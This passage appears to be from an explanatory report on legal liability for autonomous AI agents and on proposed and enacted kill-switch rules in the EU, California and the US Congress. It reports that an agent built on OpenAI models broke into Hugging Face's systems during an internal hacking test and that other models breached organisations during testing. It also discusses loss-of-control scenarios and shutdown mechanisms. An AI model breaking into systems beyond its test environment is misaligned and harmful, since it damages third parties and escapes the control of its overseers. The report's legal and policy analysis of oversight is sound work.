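Andrew Ferguson took the position at the Federal Trade Commission that whoever designed an agent's instructions and granted its authority should answer for it. In the distributor's case, that could mean two companies, since the vendor wrote some of the instructions and the distributor supplied the login. Under Ferguson's position, neither company should rely on the agent's autonomy as a defense, but the position doesn't establish how to divide liability between them.

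| Rule | What makes someone liable | Effect of having no control at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness that causes harm | A defence, unless the person should have arranged for control beforehand |
| Animals Act, dangerous species | Being the animal's keeper | None |
| Animals Act, other animals | Being the keeper and knowing about the dangerous characteristic | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Making a defective product | Depends on whether the manufacturer could still supply updates |
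| California's AB 316 | Nothing by itself, since it only removes a defence | Can still be evidence about fault or foreseeability |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. Stan (2026) wrote in August that nobody could yet say who was liable for such a breach, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* Stan also wrote that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had breached other organisations during testing.

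OpenAI is the obvious defendant because it owned the models, trained them and chose to run the test. Hugging Face therefore wouldn't have to work out which of several companies was responsible, but it would still have to find a legal claim that fits.

Hugging Face's most natural claim is negligence. OpenAI could hardly call the harm unforeseeable, because it was testing how well its models could attack computers. AB 316, if it applied, would also stop OpenAI from blaming the agent's autonomy. But Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and OpenAI would have most of the evidence. Hugging Face might also have trouble recovering the cost of its investigation. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak sue for negligence over purely financial losses. Hugging Face would have a stronger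 claim if it could show damage to its property.

A hacking claim could fail for lack of intent. American federal law lets some victims of hacking sue, but they must prove that someone knowingly or intentionally accessed the computer without permission. OpenAI could reply that no person meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. AB 316 wouldn't solve this problem even in a state court, because it removes a defence but still leaves the plaintiff to prove intent. Gervais and Nay's proposal would matter most here, because a court that followed it could treat the agent's persistence as evidence of intent and attribute that intent to OpenAI.

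A judge might instead hold OpenAI strictly liable, like the owner of an escaped tiger, and make it pay however careful it had been. The arguments for strict liability are unusually strong here because OpenAI chose to bring out dangerous behaviour for its own purposes, it could have contained the test more securely, and Hugging Face had no part in the decision. But American courts would have to extend their rules on dangerous activities to cover software.

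OpenAI also had the means of stopping its own agent, so making the company pay would not be a clear example of liability without control. Suppose instead that an anonymous user had downloaded an open-weight model and used it to break into Hugging Face. The user, not the developer, could have stopped that copy, but the developer would be easier to find. Making the developer pay would compensate Hugging Face, but it would also make releasing models more expensive, so careful users would lose access to some of them.

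### The European stop button

Under liability rules, each owner decides how much control is worth paying for. Lawmakers can instead require owners to have a means of stopping the system, as they already do for firms that trade by algorithm.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can monitor them, override their output, and interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when a self-driving lorry loses power in the fast lane.

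The company using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Its own staff therefore operate the stop switch that the maker builds. A night supervisor at a company with a high-risk system would have a way to stop it, which the distributor's supervisor lacks.

The distributor's supervisor wouldn't benefit, though, because buying pans isn't a high-risk use. Those uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Article 14 also doesn't limit how long a stop may take, and it doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules.

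### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered very large AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any altered versions of it, but only models and versions "controlled by a developer".

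Those four words made it possible for developers to comply with the bill. Supporters of open-weight models had objected to an earlier draft that seemed to require developers to shut down copies on other people's machines. But the words also meant that the duty to be able to shut down a model ended just when the model became hard to stop, such as when someone stole its weights. However, the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources their customers used for such models.

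Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his objection that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" regardless of where a system was deployed or how risky it was.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the company holds the switch and the government can order the company to use it. The process would be as follows:

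1. A covered company maintains the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.
2. It reports any covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.
3. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown.
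4. The company confirms that it has obeyed, preserves the model's weights and records, and notifies users where practicable. The department then checks.
5. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. It can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

Under the bill, a company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company at that threshold, the maximum penalty for defying an order would be nearly fifteen times its daily earnings from the technology.

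The duty to maintain a switch would probably prevent more harm than the power to order its use. Fifteen days is far too long to wait for a report about a fast-moving agent, and the Secretary then has to consult two other officials before ordering a shutdown. A company that has the switch can use it at once. The order would matter mainly if the company refused to stop the model, perhaps because it was making a lot of money.

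The bill doesn't set a time limit for a shutdown or require companies to practise one, though the department could write such requirements into its rules. The failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September suggests that they would be useful.

Many systems would escape the bill:

- Models that cost $100 million or less in computing to develop.
- Companies that earn less than $500 million from the technology, or offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.
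- Copies that a company runs only for itself, such as one in the distributor's basement.
- Probably, developers that only publish weights, because the bill covers companies that both operate a system and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar.

The department would have to revise the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available, and those revisions might close the last gap.

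The bill might not have covered the breach that gave it momentum. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the test ended when the agent reached Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing", and OpenAI would presumably rely on that phrase. A clearer bill would exempt what happens inside a test and cover whatever escapes from it.

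In other respects the definition of an incident is very broad. It includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if this causes no damage. Read literally, this could include an agent that misunderstands its job and buys the wrong brand of pan. The department would have to rely on the requirement of a proportionate response to avoid shutting down a whole model over one such mistake.

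The bill would help the distributor if its vendor were large enough to be covered, because the vendor would have to be able to suspend a single account. But the bill gives customers no right to demand a suspension, so the distributor would still need the vendor to promise in their contract to suspend an account on request.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

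### Other proposals in Congress and California

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a similar duty in his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency mechanism (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill in September, and that the Senate blocked it. A single senator can block such a request, so the result shows only that the bill lacked unanimous support.

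On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. Newsom asked for recommendations but didn't require any company to install a kill switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield, whose work on making agents answerable was discussed earlier.

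California published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists "verified" protocols for companies to shut down their own models, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The protocols would improve on the federal bill if "verified" meant that an outsider watched the company stop a model. The legislature would have to enact the recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly.

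| Measure | Who would hold the switch | What escapes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The deployer's staff, using controls the maker builds | Systems outside the high-risk categories | Law, but doesn't apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer; operators of large computing clusters | Smaller models; for the developer's switch, copies it doesn't control | Vetoed in September 2024 |
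| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, which the federal government could order to act | Smaller models and companies, private copies, incidents during tests | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer would have to install it | Less advanced systems | Blocked in the Senate when its sponsor sought to speed it up |
| California's 2026 recommendations | The company, which the state could order to act | Depends on the legislation | Proposals only |

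### Objections to compulsory switches

Critics can object that a switch in one place won't stop a system that runs in many. This is a strong objection to relying on these laws for downloaded models, but a much weaker one for a model that runs only on its developer's servers or on a few large clouds. Congressman Ted Lieu argues that such models are the urgent problem. According to his *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said in August that advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies. A law that could stop those models would be worth having even if it left others running, unless it persuaded people that the whole problem was solved.

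Misuse is a harder problem. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it is unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. An official might call an incident an emergency to punish a company that had annoyed the government. This worry is plausible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which a judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

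The Kill Switch Act has some protections against this. The response must be proportionate, the Secretary must report each order to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the Secretary who issued the order also rules on any request to reconsider it, and the request doesn't pause the shutdown. An automatic pause would be worse, since a dangerous model could keep running during the dispute. A better compromise might be for each order to take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

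A justified shutdown could also harm people who had done nothing wrong. For example, a hospital might depend on the same model as the customer whose agent caused the incident. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and one option is to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Act doesn't provide compensation for customers who lose service. Bureau of AI advises companies to find out in advance what would break if someone shut down a model they rely on.

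Finally, a duty to keep a shutdown switch could discourage developers from releasing open weights, because they couldn't comply for downloaded copies. SB 1047 avoided this by covering only copies the developer controlled, and the Kill Switch Act mostly avoids it by covering hosted services. Both therefore leave downloaded copies without a compulsory switch. A legislature that wanted to cover those copies too would do better to put the duty on whoever runs them. For example, it could require a large cloud company to be able to stop a customer's copy of Kimi K3, without requiring Moonshot to stop copies it doesn't control.
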